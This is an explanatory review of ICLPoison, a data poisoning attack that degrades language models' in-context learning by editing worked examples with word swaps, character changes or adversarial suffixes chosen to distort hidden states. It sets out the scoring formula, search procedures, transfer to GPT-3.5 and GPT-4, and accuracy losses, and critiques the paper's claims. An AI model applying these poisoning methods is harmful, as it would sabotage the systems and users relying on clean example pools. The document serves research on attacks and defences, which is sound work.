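# ICLPoison: data poisoning attacks that degrade in-context learning

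## In-context learning and the threat of poisoned examples

ICLPoison is an attack on language models that pick up a task from worked examples in their prompt. The attacker changes a few words or characters in each example, or adds a few tokens at its end, which makes the model get more answers wrong across the whole task. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on open models and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A first version appeared online in February 2024, and the final version appeared in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

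### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning (ICL) means that a model does a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training fixed. An example is one input together with its label. Suppose the task is to mark film reviews as positive or negative. In the format that He and colleagues use, with their default of five examples, a prompt looks like this (the reviews are invented):

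```
a warm, funny and generous film→positive
two hours of noise and no story→negative
the cast is superb from start to finish→positive
i wanted to leave after ten minutes→negative
a clever script that never drags→positive
the jokes are stale and the ending is worse→
```

The last line is the query, the new input that the model must label. The prompt doesn't state the task. It ends at an arrow, and the model continues it with the next token (a word or piece of a word). For classification, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe getting the answer by ignoring every continuation except the permitted labels, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, and taking the most probable label.

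The examples come from a larger labelled dataset, the example pool. The user draws k of them at random, joins them and adds the query. If an attacker controls only part of the pool, the random draw determines whether a prompt includes any poisoned examples. If one example in ten is poisoned and the pool is large, a prompt with five examples contains at least one poisoned example about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If one in five is poisoned, the figure is 67%.

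### Where the task sits inside the model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. In the prompt above, the final arrow's hidden states matter most because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's state at the top layer. The examples can therefore affect the answer only through the states at that position.

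Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that much of the information about the task arrives well before the model's top layer. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copied the hidden state of the final arrow at one layer. Plum was a dummy query, used so that the copied state would not depend on the query being tested. Then they ran the model on "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. If the copied vector carries the task ("give the colour"), the model should answer "Yellow".

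Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, the procedure kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the same models with neither examples nor the copied state reached only 10 to 20%. It worked best at an intermediate layer. Such a copied state is now commonly called a "task vector".

In an experiment more relevant to sabotage, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the state from a different task. Given examples that turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, plus a state from the gerund task, the model produced the correct gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. So good examples in the prompt can have little effect on a model's output if the state at the last token represents a different task.

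ICLPoison builds on this finding, but He and colleagues also assume that pushing the state a long way in some arbitrary direction will ruin the task. That doesn't follow from the finding, because Hendel and colleagues replaced one well-formed state with another. They also used tasks with single-token answers, such as translation and naming capital cities, and did not test sentiment classification.

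Later research has substantially narrowed the second gap. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied classification in seven models, including Llama2-7B. Their datasets included SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that He and colleagues also use. They followed the last token's state from layer to layer. In the early layers, the states for positive and negative queries separate enough for a simple classifier trained on them to tell them apart. From the middle layers on, the direction that separates them aligns with the direction the model uses to choose between the label words. Only this alignment depends heavily on the examples. Without any examples, the states separate almost as well, but accuracy is about 80 points lower. So the model can already tell a good review from a bad one, and the examples mostly get it to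 express the difference as "positive" or "negative".

Yang and colleagues also found that components called induction heads help do this. An induction head looks back to what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Here, it looks from the final arrow to the labels that followed the earlier arrows. When they switched off the 10% of heads that behaved most like this, accuracy fell from about 81% to 2.5%, compared with 79% when they switched off the same number of random heads. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports the same two-phase pattern on SST-2, on the news dataset AG News and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. Later work also supports the importance of the middle layers. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), for instance, task information in the hidden states peaks at mid-depth.

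The idea that a single vector can carry any task has not held up. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector behaves like a single example blended from all the real ones, and that a single example can't pin down certain mappings. They tested a task that turns lowercase letters into uppercase and uppercase letters into lowercase. With ten ordinary examples, LLaMA-7B got every answer right. With the task vector alone, it got 55% right, close to chance, because it produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

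The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the Hendel-style procedure on Qwen3-4B, a much more recent model. The procedure scored 92% on converting text to uppercase, against 100% for ordinary ICL. It scored under 2% on reversing a sequence, against 44%, and 0% on removing duplicates, against 24%. Xiong and colleagues then traced where the model held the useful information. For the uppercase task, it was mostly at the fixed tokens of the prompt's template, in certain layers. For reversal, it was spread over the template and the content of the query, and for removing duplicates, it was mainly at the answer tokens.

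In the experiments in Cheng and Zhang's (2026) preprint, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, swapping the state at any one position never transferred a task. This is compatible with the result from Hendel and colleagues because Cheng and Zhang swapped states at the end of the last example and at the start of the query, but not at the final arrow.

This gives ICLPoison reasonable support, because it attacks classification with short labels, where the last token's state seems to carry much of the information the examples supply. The case for extending the attack to tasks with long or intricate outputs is much weaker, and He and colleagues don't try to extend it.

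### Poisoning without training

Data poisoning means inserting crafted samples into the data a machine learning system learns from, in order to change its behavior. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack plants a rule that changes the output only when a chosen trigger appears, such as an odd phrase, so the model appears normal until someone uses the trigger.

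ICLPoison is an untargeted attack that needs no trigger and does not single out any particular query. Earlier attacks on ICL that He and colleagues review planted backdoors, either by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data beforehand or by putting triggers into the examples, where a person might notice them.

Zhao and colleagues treat poisoning as an attack on the training phase. ICLPoison uses the term more broadly, since the altered data reach the model while it is in use and its weights never change. The term still makes sense if we think of the example pool as ICL's training set. But a model trained on poisoned data stays damaged until someone repairs or retrains it, whereas the damage from ICLPoison ends when the bad examples are removed from the pool.

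The fixed weights also make the attack harder to design. Training an ordinary classifier minimises a known measure of error, the loss, so an attacker can search for data that will lead training to a bad model. ICL has no training step between reading the examples and answering the query, so there is no training loss to attack. He and colleagues target the hidden states instead. They prefer edits that move the last token's state a long way at every layer, scoring each edit by the layer where the state moves least.

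The search is even harder in text. An attacker can change a pixel's colour by an amount too small to see, but can only change a word by replacing it with another, which a human reader may well notice.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

He and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert altered examples into the pool and can run an open model, called the surrogate, to work out which alterations do the most harm. The attacker needs access to the surrogate's hidden states, so a model behind a commercial interface won't work for this step. The attacker does not know which model the victim uses, what queries will come in, what template the prompt follows or how many examples it contains.

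Some of the paper's experiments relax these limits. In the main tests on open models, the surrogate is the victim's own model, every example in the pool is poisoned, and the attacker and victim use the same template. The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closer to the stated threat in one respect, because the surrogate is a different model, Llama2-7B.

How would poisoned examples get into a pool? He and colleagues suggest several routes:

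- An organisation gathers its data from many sources, and one of them is hostile.
- A third-party service that sits between the user and the model inserts poisoned examples into the prompt.
- Someone downloads a complete dataset that the attacker prepared, in which case every example is bad.
- Hospitals or physicians alter electronic health records to increase their revenue, and a medical system then draws its examples from those records.

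He and colleagues report no case in which any of these scenarios happened with ICL. The first three are plausible enough, given how casually people assemble datasets. The medical one fits the attack less well, because a hospital that pads its bills wants particular errors in its own favour, which requires a targeted attack. ICLPoison makes a system worse at everything, so it is better suited to sabotage than to fraud.

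### Why the attack leaves the labels alone

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that giving examples the wrong labels, the obvious way to spoil them, often does surprisingly little harm. The study tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, running each model in two ways with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random picks from the permitted ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Models usually did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples, although such labels lowered the classification performance of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model, by nearly 10%.

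Other changes did more damage. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. They argue that examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how the prompt is laid out, and that the pairing of each input with its label matters much less. Yang and colleagues' account fits with this, since a model that already separates good reviews from bad ones mostly needs to find out which words to answer with.

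This gives an attacker a reason to edit inputs, and ICLPoison edits them while leaving every label unchanged. The comparison with Min and colleagues is loose because they replaced whole sentences, whereas ICLPoison makes at most five small edits per example in the standard tests.

Random labels also do more harm than He and colleagues suggest. They write that random labelling lowers accuracy by less than 7%, in line with Min and colleagues, but among their own results for Llama2-7B this holds only for SST-2. On Emo, a set of Twitter messages with four emotion labels, random labels alone cut the same model's accuracy from 73.1% to 43.6%. Crude relabelling would therefore already be a serious attack on some tasks. But anyone who reads the pool can catch it, because a glowing review marked "negative" is obviously wrong. A quick check may well miss a review that has the right label and only a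 word or two changed.

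## How ICLPoison chooses its edits

The attacker edits each example in the pool separately, before the victim uses the pool, and the edits stay fixed afterwards.

### Scoring an edit

To stand in for the victim's unknown queries, He and colleagues use a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did. The attacker joins one example to it in the usual format:

```
the cast is superb from start to finish→positive
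the jokes are stale and the ending is worse→
```

The attacker runs the surrogate on this prompt and records the hidden state of the final arrow at every layer. Then the attacker edits the example's input, perhaps by changing "superb" to "splendid", leaves the label and the dummy query alone, and records the states again. Each layer now has two vectors, h for the original text and h′ for the edited one. The attacker scales both to length 1, takes the distance between them, and keeps the smallest distance over the L layers:

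```
distance at layer l:   d_l = ‖ h_l/‖h_l‖ − h′_l/‖h′_l‖ ‖
distortion:            D   = min(d_1, d_2, …, d_L)
```

The attack looks for the edit within the budget that gives the largest D. Hidden states are much longer vectors at some layers than at others, so without the scaling, the layers with the shortest vectors would tend to set the minimum because those vectors are short.

Once both vectors have length 1, the distance between them depends only on their angle and equals √(2 − 2 × cosine). The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way (cosine 1) and about 1.41 when they are at right angles (cosine 0).

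Suppose a model has three layers, and one edit leaves cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 between the old and new states. The distances are 0.45, 0.63 and 0.32, so the edit scores 0.32, the smallest of the three. A second edit leaves a cosine similarity of 0.85 at every layer. All its distances are 0.55, so it scores 0.55, and ICLPoison chooses the second edit.

Averaging the distances over layers would select the same edit here, but the average and the minimum can favor different edits. A third edit, with cosines of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.99, would turn the state sharply at two layers (distances of 1.18) and hardly at all at the other (0.14). Its average distance of 0.84 is the highest of the three edits, but its distortion is the lowest, at only 0.14.

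### Why the least disturbed layer sets the score

ICLPoison is designed to choose edits that disturb the whole model. The February 2024 version of the paper supports this design with a test in which He and colleagues added noise to the hidden states of Llama2-7B. Disturbing all the layers hurt accuracy more than disturbing one.

That is a reason to prefer disturbing many layers, but a fairly weak reason to prefer the minimum over the average. Disturbing every layer presumably also adds more noise in total, so some extra damage is to be expected. The published paper doesn't compare the minimum with any other way of combining the layers.

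Taking the minimum may also mean that the first few layers often determine the score. The final arrow is the same token before and after the edit, so its vector is identical in both prompts when it enters the first layer. It can change only as the layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so the distance is likely to be small in the first few layers. Yet the work by Hendel and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues suggests that the examples have most of their effect in the middle layers. The attack may still work, since later layers build on changes in early ones, but the score may be a rather indirect measure of damage to the task.

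### A score without a label

The formula includes neither the query's correct label nor the model's answer. The attacker therefore can't steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, and never checks during the search whether the answer has become wrong.

This makes the attack easier to mount, because the attacker needs no labelled queries. It also limits the damage one should expect, because the score does not favour the wrong label over the right one. If the edits only removed the information in the examples, the model would have to guess, and with two labels it would still be right about half the time.

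The attacker also computes every edit in a prompt unlike the victim's, with one example instead of several and a different query. Two edits that each move the state a long way could move it in opposing directions and partly cancel, and the method has no step to prevent this. The accuracy tests measure whether the damage survives in a full prompt.

### Three ways to search

There are too many combinations of edits to try them all, since the attacker must run the surrogate to score each one. A 15-word review with a budget of five word replacements and 50 candidates for each word has more than 900 billion combinations. He and colleagues therefore use greedy searches, which choose one edit at a time and don't look for the best combination. For this review, a greedy search needs about 265 runs.

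In **synonym replacement**, the attacker first deletes each word of the input in turn and computes the distortion between the full text and the text without that word. The attacker selects the words whose deletion causes the most distortion, up to the budget. For each selected word, the attacker looks up the words with the most similar GloVe vectors, which are published word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other in large amounts of text. The attacker then tries each candidate in the sentence, holding the other words fixed, and keeps the one that causes the most distortion.

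**Character replacement** works the same way on single characters. The attacker ranks characters by the effect of deleting them, then tries every letter, digit, punctuation mark and space in each chosen position.

**The adversarial suffix** leaves the original text intact and adds tokens after it, before the arrow and the label. The attacker starts with as many random tokens as the budget allows, then goes through the positions in order, trying every token in the model's vocabulary at each one and keeping the token that causes the most distortion.

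The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the budget. He and colleagues give these averages, in seconds per example, for SST-2 on Llama2-7B:

| Budget | Synonym replacement | Character replacement | Adversarial suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71 | 43 | 127 |
| 3 | 206 | 118 | 369 |
| 5 | 343 | 197 | 571 |

At budget 5, poisoning a pool of 1,000 such examples would take about four days with synonyms, a little over two with characters and six and a half with suffixes. That's slow but feasible, since the attacker works offline and can take as long as necessary, as He and colleagues point out. The attacker can also split the pool between machines, because no example's edits depend on another's.

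The suffix times don't fit the published algorithm very well, though. Each extra character edit takes about 38 seconds, for about a hundred candidates. At that rate, testing all 32,000 tokens in Llama2's vocabulary would take more than three hours for each suffix token, but the measured time is under two minutes. The program probably either scores many candidates at once or tries only part of the vocabulary. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which, because searching a small random part of the vocabulary would make the attack weaker.

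### Whether a reader would notice

He and colleagues require that the edits be imperceptible to humans, and they enforce this mainly by capping the number of edits at five. Five edits can still change much of a short text. SST-2 inputs average 14.8 tokens, so five changed words are about a third of the text, or more, since some words take up several tokens. The inputs in CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not) and Poem (lines of verse labelled by sentiment) average between 10 and 11 tokens, so the share is nearly half. Only the AG News items, at about 62 tokens, are long enough for five changes to be a small fraction.

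The paper shows samples of all three kinds of edit, and most of them are easy to spot. One synonym sample reads "should i queried give two qursion yeah are you marry". Five of its ten words are replacements, including "qursion", which isn't a word. In a news item about Roger Federer, character replacement produces "Federgr", "believDs" and "cfpable". The suffixes are strings such as "Anti Africa OH Min==", and He and colleagues concede that a reader can easily detect these.

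The ICLPoison paper describes the other two kinds of edit as subtler, which is fair for some texts. The tweets in the Emo dataset are already full of typos, so a stray letter is less noticeable there than in a news report.

#### Neighbours that aren't synonyms

A deeper problem with the word edits is that GloVe neighbours need not be synonyms. GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, as opposites often do. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the two adjectives fill the same slot. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east".

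Other replacements don't fit the context. In one of the paper's news samples, "crude" oil becomes "coarse" oil, and the United States becomes the "West States" in one printed version and the "unified states" in another.

The selection rule probably makes this worse. Among the neighbours of a word, the attacker keeps the one that moves the hidden states furthest, and a faithful synonym is likely to move them least. The running times also hint at a long list of candidates. Each extra word costs about 68 seconds, against 38 for each extra character, and He and colleagues attribute such gaps to the number of options. Letters and digits alone make 62 options, so the search may be trying a hundred or more neighbours per word, far more than most English words have synonyms. (Looking up the neighbours takes time too, so this is only a rough inference.)

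Better tools existed. For ranking and replacing words, He and colleagues follow a procedure similar to TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built to fool text classifiers. But TextFooler has several safeguards that the ICLPoison paper doesn't describe:

- It takes synonyms from the adjusted vectors of Mrkšić and colleagues, who used dictionaries to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. The adjustment takes under two minutes on a laptop.
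- It considers at most 50 candidates per word, and drops any whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.7 or less.
- It leaves common words such as "the" and "when" alone, and replaces a word only with one of the same part of speech.
- It compares the whole sentence before and after, and rejects a swap that changes the meaning too much.

If several candidates change the classifier's answer, TextFooler, unlike ICLPoison, uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Jin and colleagues needed to replace only 14 to 17% of the words in short film reviews, and they had people judge the results for grammar, meaning and label.

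#### What human readers found in similar attacks

He and colleagues offer their samples "for human evaluation" but report no study in which people judged them. Their evidence on stealth comes from perplexity scores and grammar checkers, neither of which measures whether the label still fits the text.

Studies of similar attacks cast doubt on the claim. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated word swaps from four attacks. TextFooler did best, but only 22% and 24% of its swaps scored above "somewhat agree" for similarity in the study's two set-ups. In a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, including TextFooler. The participants marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. The researchers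 excluded character-level attacks because people detect them easily and spelling checkers can undo them.

These figures don't apply directly to ICLPoison. The survey asked people whether a computer had altered each text, which must have made them more suspicious than someone skimming a dataset. Still, ICLPoison describes fewer safeguards than TextFooler does, so there is little reason to think its edits would be harder to spot for readers who are looking for them.

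In the same survey, people gave the original sentiment label to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The rate varied widely between attacks. TextFooler's texts kept their label 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly worse than the originals, while texts from two other attacks kept theirs only 55.4% of the time, close to guessing.

This matters because ICLPoison is supposed to leave each example correctly labelled. If a swap turns "cheap" into "expensive" in a positive review, the unchanged label may no longer be correct. The problem is clearest in CoLA. One printed sample, apparently from that dataset, adds "Anti Africa OH Min==" to the end of a normal sentence about a tree dropping its fruit. If its label was "acceptable", the suffix has made that label false. Random labels do little harm to Llama2-7B on SST-2, so accidental mislabelling probably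 doesn't cause most of the damage there. But it does weaken the idea that a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

### Earlier attacks on the examples

He and colleagues compare ICLPoison only with clean examples and random labels because, they write, they are the first to study poisoning attacks in ICL. That claim is too broad. Nine months before ICLPoison appeared, *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) presented advICL, which also makes small changes to the examples in a prompt and leaves the query alone. The ICLPoison paper neither cites advICL nor compares against it.

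advICL takes the more direct route. For a given query, the attacker looks for edits to the examples that lower the probability the model gives to the correct label. The edits swap words, or insert, delete and swap characters, and each edited example must keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 to its original. The attacker needs the probabilities of the model's next tokens but not its hidden states. He and colleagues list attacks without access to a model's internals as future work, and advICL already was one, for any model that returns those probabilities.

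Wang and colleagues also had human annotators check the edited examples for coherence, grammar and fluency, and about 90% passed. The check was small, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that small studies like this have tended to be too optimistic, but ICLPoison has no equivalent.

The basic version of advICL needs to know the query, but Wang and colleagues also built a version that, like ICLPoison, does not. The attacker takes a set of examples and 15 sample queries with known answers, edits the examples to attack each query in turn, and keeps new edits only if they lower accuracy on the whole sample. After three rounds, the attacker has a single set of edited examples to use against queries outside the sample. With eight examples in the prompt, this cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy on unseen SST-2 queries from 93.7% to 55.3%. On DBpedia, a topic dataset with 14 labels, accuracy fell from 78.6% to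 21.7%. On RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the edits had little effect, lowering accuracy from 63.9% to 57.7%.

ICLPoison makes two narrower advances over Wang and colleagues' advICL. advICL edits a particular set of examples together, and the victim has to use that set. ICLPoison edits each example alone, so that it can do harm in whatever random selection the victim draws from the pool, which fits the idea of a poisoned dataset much better. ICLPoison also targets hidden states, which removes the need for sample queries with known answers.

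Without a direct comparison, it is unclear whether hidden states are a better target than the answer itself. This can't be determined from the published results, because the two papers use different models, prompt formats and limits on the edits. A fair test would run both attacks on the same model with the same edit limits, and give advICL's version for unseen queries a few labelled queries.

*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack that predates ICLPoison, and He and colleagues do cite a thesis version of it. The attack adds suffixes to the examples, as ICLPoison's third variant does, but chooses the tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. It is designed to make the model give one chosen answer, such as "positive", whatever the query.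 Its formula therefore requires a target label, which He and colleagues deliberately leave out of theirs.

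## What the attack did to accuracy

He et al. tested ICLPoison on eight models and five classification datasets. SST-2 and CoLA have two labels each, Poem has three, and Emo and AG News have four. The six open models were Pythia-2.8B, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. The other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are available only through OpenAI's API.

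In the main tests, the whole pool is poisoned, with a budget of five edits per example. Each prompt contains five examples, and every accuracy figure is an average over five runs. For the Llama2-7B and GPT-4 results in the table below, the surrogate is Llama2-7B.

| Model and dataset | Chance level | Clean | Random labels | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
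| Llama2-7B, SST-2 | 50 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B, CoLA | 50 | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama2-7B, Poem | 33 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| Llama2-7B, Emo | 25 | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama2-7B, AG News | 25 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4, SST-2 | 50 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4, CoLA | 50 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
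| GPT-4, Poem | 33 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4, Emo | 25 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4, AG News | 25 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

(All figures are percentages. For synonym edits on Emo, three other tables in the paper have 14.9 for Llama2-7B instead of 11.9.)

Synonym edits and suffixes each lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by an average of 57 points, and character edits lowered it by an average of 50. The other open models did about as badly. Their clean accuracy ranged from 53 to 89%, depending on the model and dataset, but with poisoned examples every score for the six models was between 9.6 and 26.8%.

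GPT-4 lost much less accuracy. Over the five datasets, it lost an average of 10.6 points to synonym edits, 8.9 to character edits and 11.3 to suffixes, against 4.2 to random labels. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more to the same edits (12.8, 11.4 and 14.3 points) but only 1.6 to random labels. On both models, all three kinds of edit lowered accuracy more than random labels did on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. On Emo, for example, GPT-4 scored 80.9% with synonym edits and 81.7% with random labels.

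In the results He et al. report, character replacement did the least damage to GPT-4 on average, which doesn't support their claim that the model is particularly susceptible to it. Character replacement produced the lowest score on only two datasets, Emo and AG News, by 0.2 and 0.1 points, less than the standard errors of the scores involved.

### Fewer edits and different prompts

The attack doesn't need all five edits to do serious harm. These are the accuracies for Llama2-7B on SST-2 with smaller budgets:

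| Budget | Synonym | Character | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

Changing one word in each example lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, and a single odd word in a review is much easier to miss than five.

Longer texts gave no protection. Synonym edits lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by 60 points on the long AG News items and by 49 on the short CoLA sentences. If the damage depended only on the share of each example that the attacker changed, the loss should have been smaller on AG News.

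The edits work about as well when the victim replaces the arrow in the prompt with a hyphen or uses the form "Q: input, A: output", the two alternatives that He and colleagues tried. With synonym edits, accuracy on SST-2 stayed between 17.9 and 18.5% in all three formats. Choosing the examples most similar to the query, instead of drawing them at random, raised clean accuracy to 91.6% but left poisoned accuracy at 17.4%.

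The effect of adding more examples is less clear. He and colleagues conclude that it makes the poisoning stronger. On SST-2, going from three examples to seven raised clean accuracy from 84.5 to 92.7%. Accuracy under synonym edits also rose, but only from 14.3 to 19.3%. The gap between the two widened by about three points only because clean accuracy rose more.

### Using edits made on another model

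The next table shows what synonym edits did on SST-2 when the surrogate was the victim's own model and when it was Llama2-7B.

| Victim | Clean | Edits from the victim's own model | Edits from Llama2-7B | Points lost to Llama2-7B's edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.5 | 17.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 85.4 | 14.8 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.8 | 19.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
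| Falcon-7B | 83.8 | 20.1 | 37.7 | 46.1 |
| MPT-7B | 89.0 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8 | not possible | 76.8 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | not possible | 81.5 | 13.6 |

The attack transfers well between the open models, keeping 64% to 86% of its effect. He et al. report that open models lost over 30 points of accuracy. This is right for SST-2, but the loss was sometimes smaller on other datasets. For example, character edits lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on CoLA by only 20.5 points.

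They also write that smaller models, such as Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, lose more accuracy from transferred edits. Among the open models, this is wrong for Pythia-2.8B, which is by far the smallest but lost the fewest points on SST-2, while MPT-7B lost the most. Pythia-2.8B started with lower accuracy, but it also kept the largest share of it. Averaged over all five datasets, synonym edits lowered its accuracy by 32.5 points and that of the other four models by 36.6 to 42.2.

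The claim fits better if it means that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 resist the attack more than the open models do. All seven victim models in the table were tested with the same edits, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The difference may be due to size, but OpenAI also trained its models to follow instructions and hold conversations, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

### Poisoning part of the pool

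He and colleagues also mixed poisoned examples with clean ones, again using Llama2-7B and SST-2. When one example in ten was poisoned, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 75.6% for synonyms, 77.5% for characters and 73.2% for suffixes. Random labels at the same rate lowered accuracy by only half a point.

These averages hide a large difference between prompts, because at a 10% rate 59% of five-example prompts contain no poisoned example at all. If those prompts still score 88.6%, the other 41% must score about 57% to bring the average down to 75.6%:

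```
0.59 × 88.6 + 0.41 × x = 75.6
x ≈ 57
```

The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other rates. These are estimates from the published averages, not measurements from the paper.

| Poisoning rate | Prompts with a poisoned example | Measured accuracy, synonym edits | Estimated accuracy on those prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | 75.6 | 57 |
| 20% | 67% | 67.1 | 57 |
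| 50% | 97% | 46.3 | 45 |
| 100% | 100% | 18.5 | 18.5 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, four in five of the affected prompts contain exactly one poisoned example. So one poisoned example among four clean ones seems to lower accuracy by roughly 30 points, a large drop given that the attack changes only five words of the review and keeps its label.

Research on conflicting examples makes this more believable. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tasks they could not do without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation the examples use. Giving a single example the wrong output lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven correct examples surrounded the bad one.

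The cause was probably different, though. In the arithmetic task, 81% of the Qwen3-4B answers that the bad example changed from right to wrong followed that example's rule. A poisoned review with a correct label doesn't give the model a competing rule in the same way. Jiao and colleagues also traced part of the damage to a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Switching these off improved performance by over 10%. If ICLPoison works similarly, disturbing every layer may be unnecessary.

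### Scores below chance

Strangely, all 90 poisoned scores for the open models in the main tests (six models, five datasets and three kinds of edit) are below chance level. On SST-2, Llama2-7B got 18.5%, although guessing or always answering "positive" would be right about half the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above chance throughout.

As the budget grows, accuracy falls past 50% to about 20%. If the attack only removed the information in the examples and the model still picked one of the labels, accuracy should level off near 50%. So either the model often gave answers that weren't labels, or it systematically gave the wrong label. He et al. don't report what the wrong answers were.

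The first explanation seems more likely. He and colleagues used each model's default way of generating text and don't mention restricting the answers to the permitted labels, so an open model that no longer recognised the task could continue the prompt with some other word. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy drop to 2.5% when they switched off the heads that help a model find the label words, so scores far below chance can occur without reversal. If Llama2-7B guessed at random whenever it gave a label, a score of 18.5% would mean that about 63% of its answers weren't labels.

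Reversal would also be surprising because a deliberate attempt to produce it in a similar-sized model only brought accuracy down to about chance. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) swapped the labels on all eight examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, not counting answers that weren't labels. It is hard to see how a few word changes, chosen without regard to the label, would lower accuracy so much further. The comparison is imperfect, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a newer model and was explicitly told to classify the review.

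However, one result suggests reversal. Accuracy under synonym edits was still only 19.2% when He and colleagues applied contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain labels. Calibration normally involves choosing among the permitted labels, which would rule out other answers, but they don't describe their implementation, so the evidence is weak.

If most of the wrong answers weren't labels, a user would notice quickly, and restricting the model to the permitted labels might recover much of the lost accuracy. Neither would hold if the model was confidently choosing the wrong label.

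### How much the hidden states contribute

The paper does not compare ICLPoison with random edits of the same kind and number, such as replacing five words with randomly chosen GloVe neighbours, so it does not show how much using hidden states to choose the edits adds. The paper tests random labels, but these are a different kind of change. The February 2024 version tests random noise, but adds it directly to the hidden states instead of the text.

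Pengfei He and colleagues argue that replacing words with synonyms or adding suffixes lowers accuracy more than editing characters does because it changes the hidden states more. They don't publish the distortion scores needed to check this.

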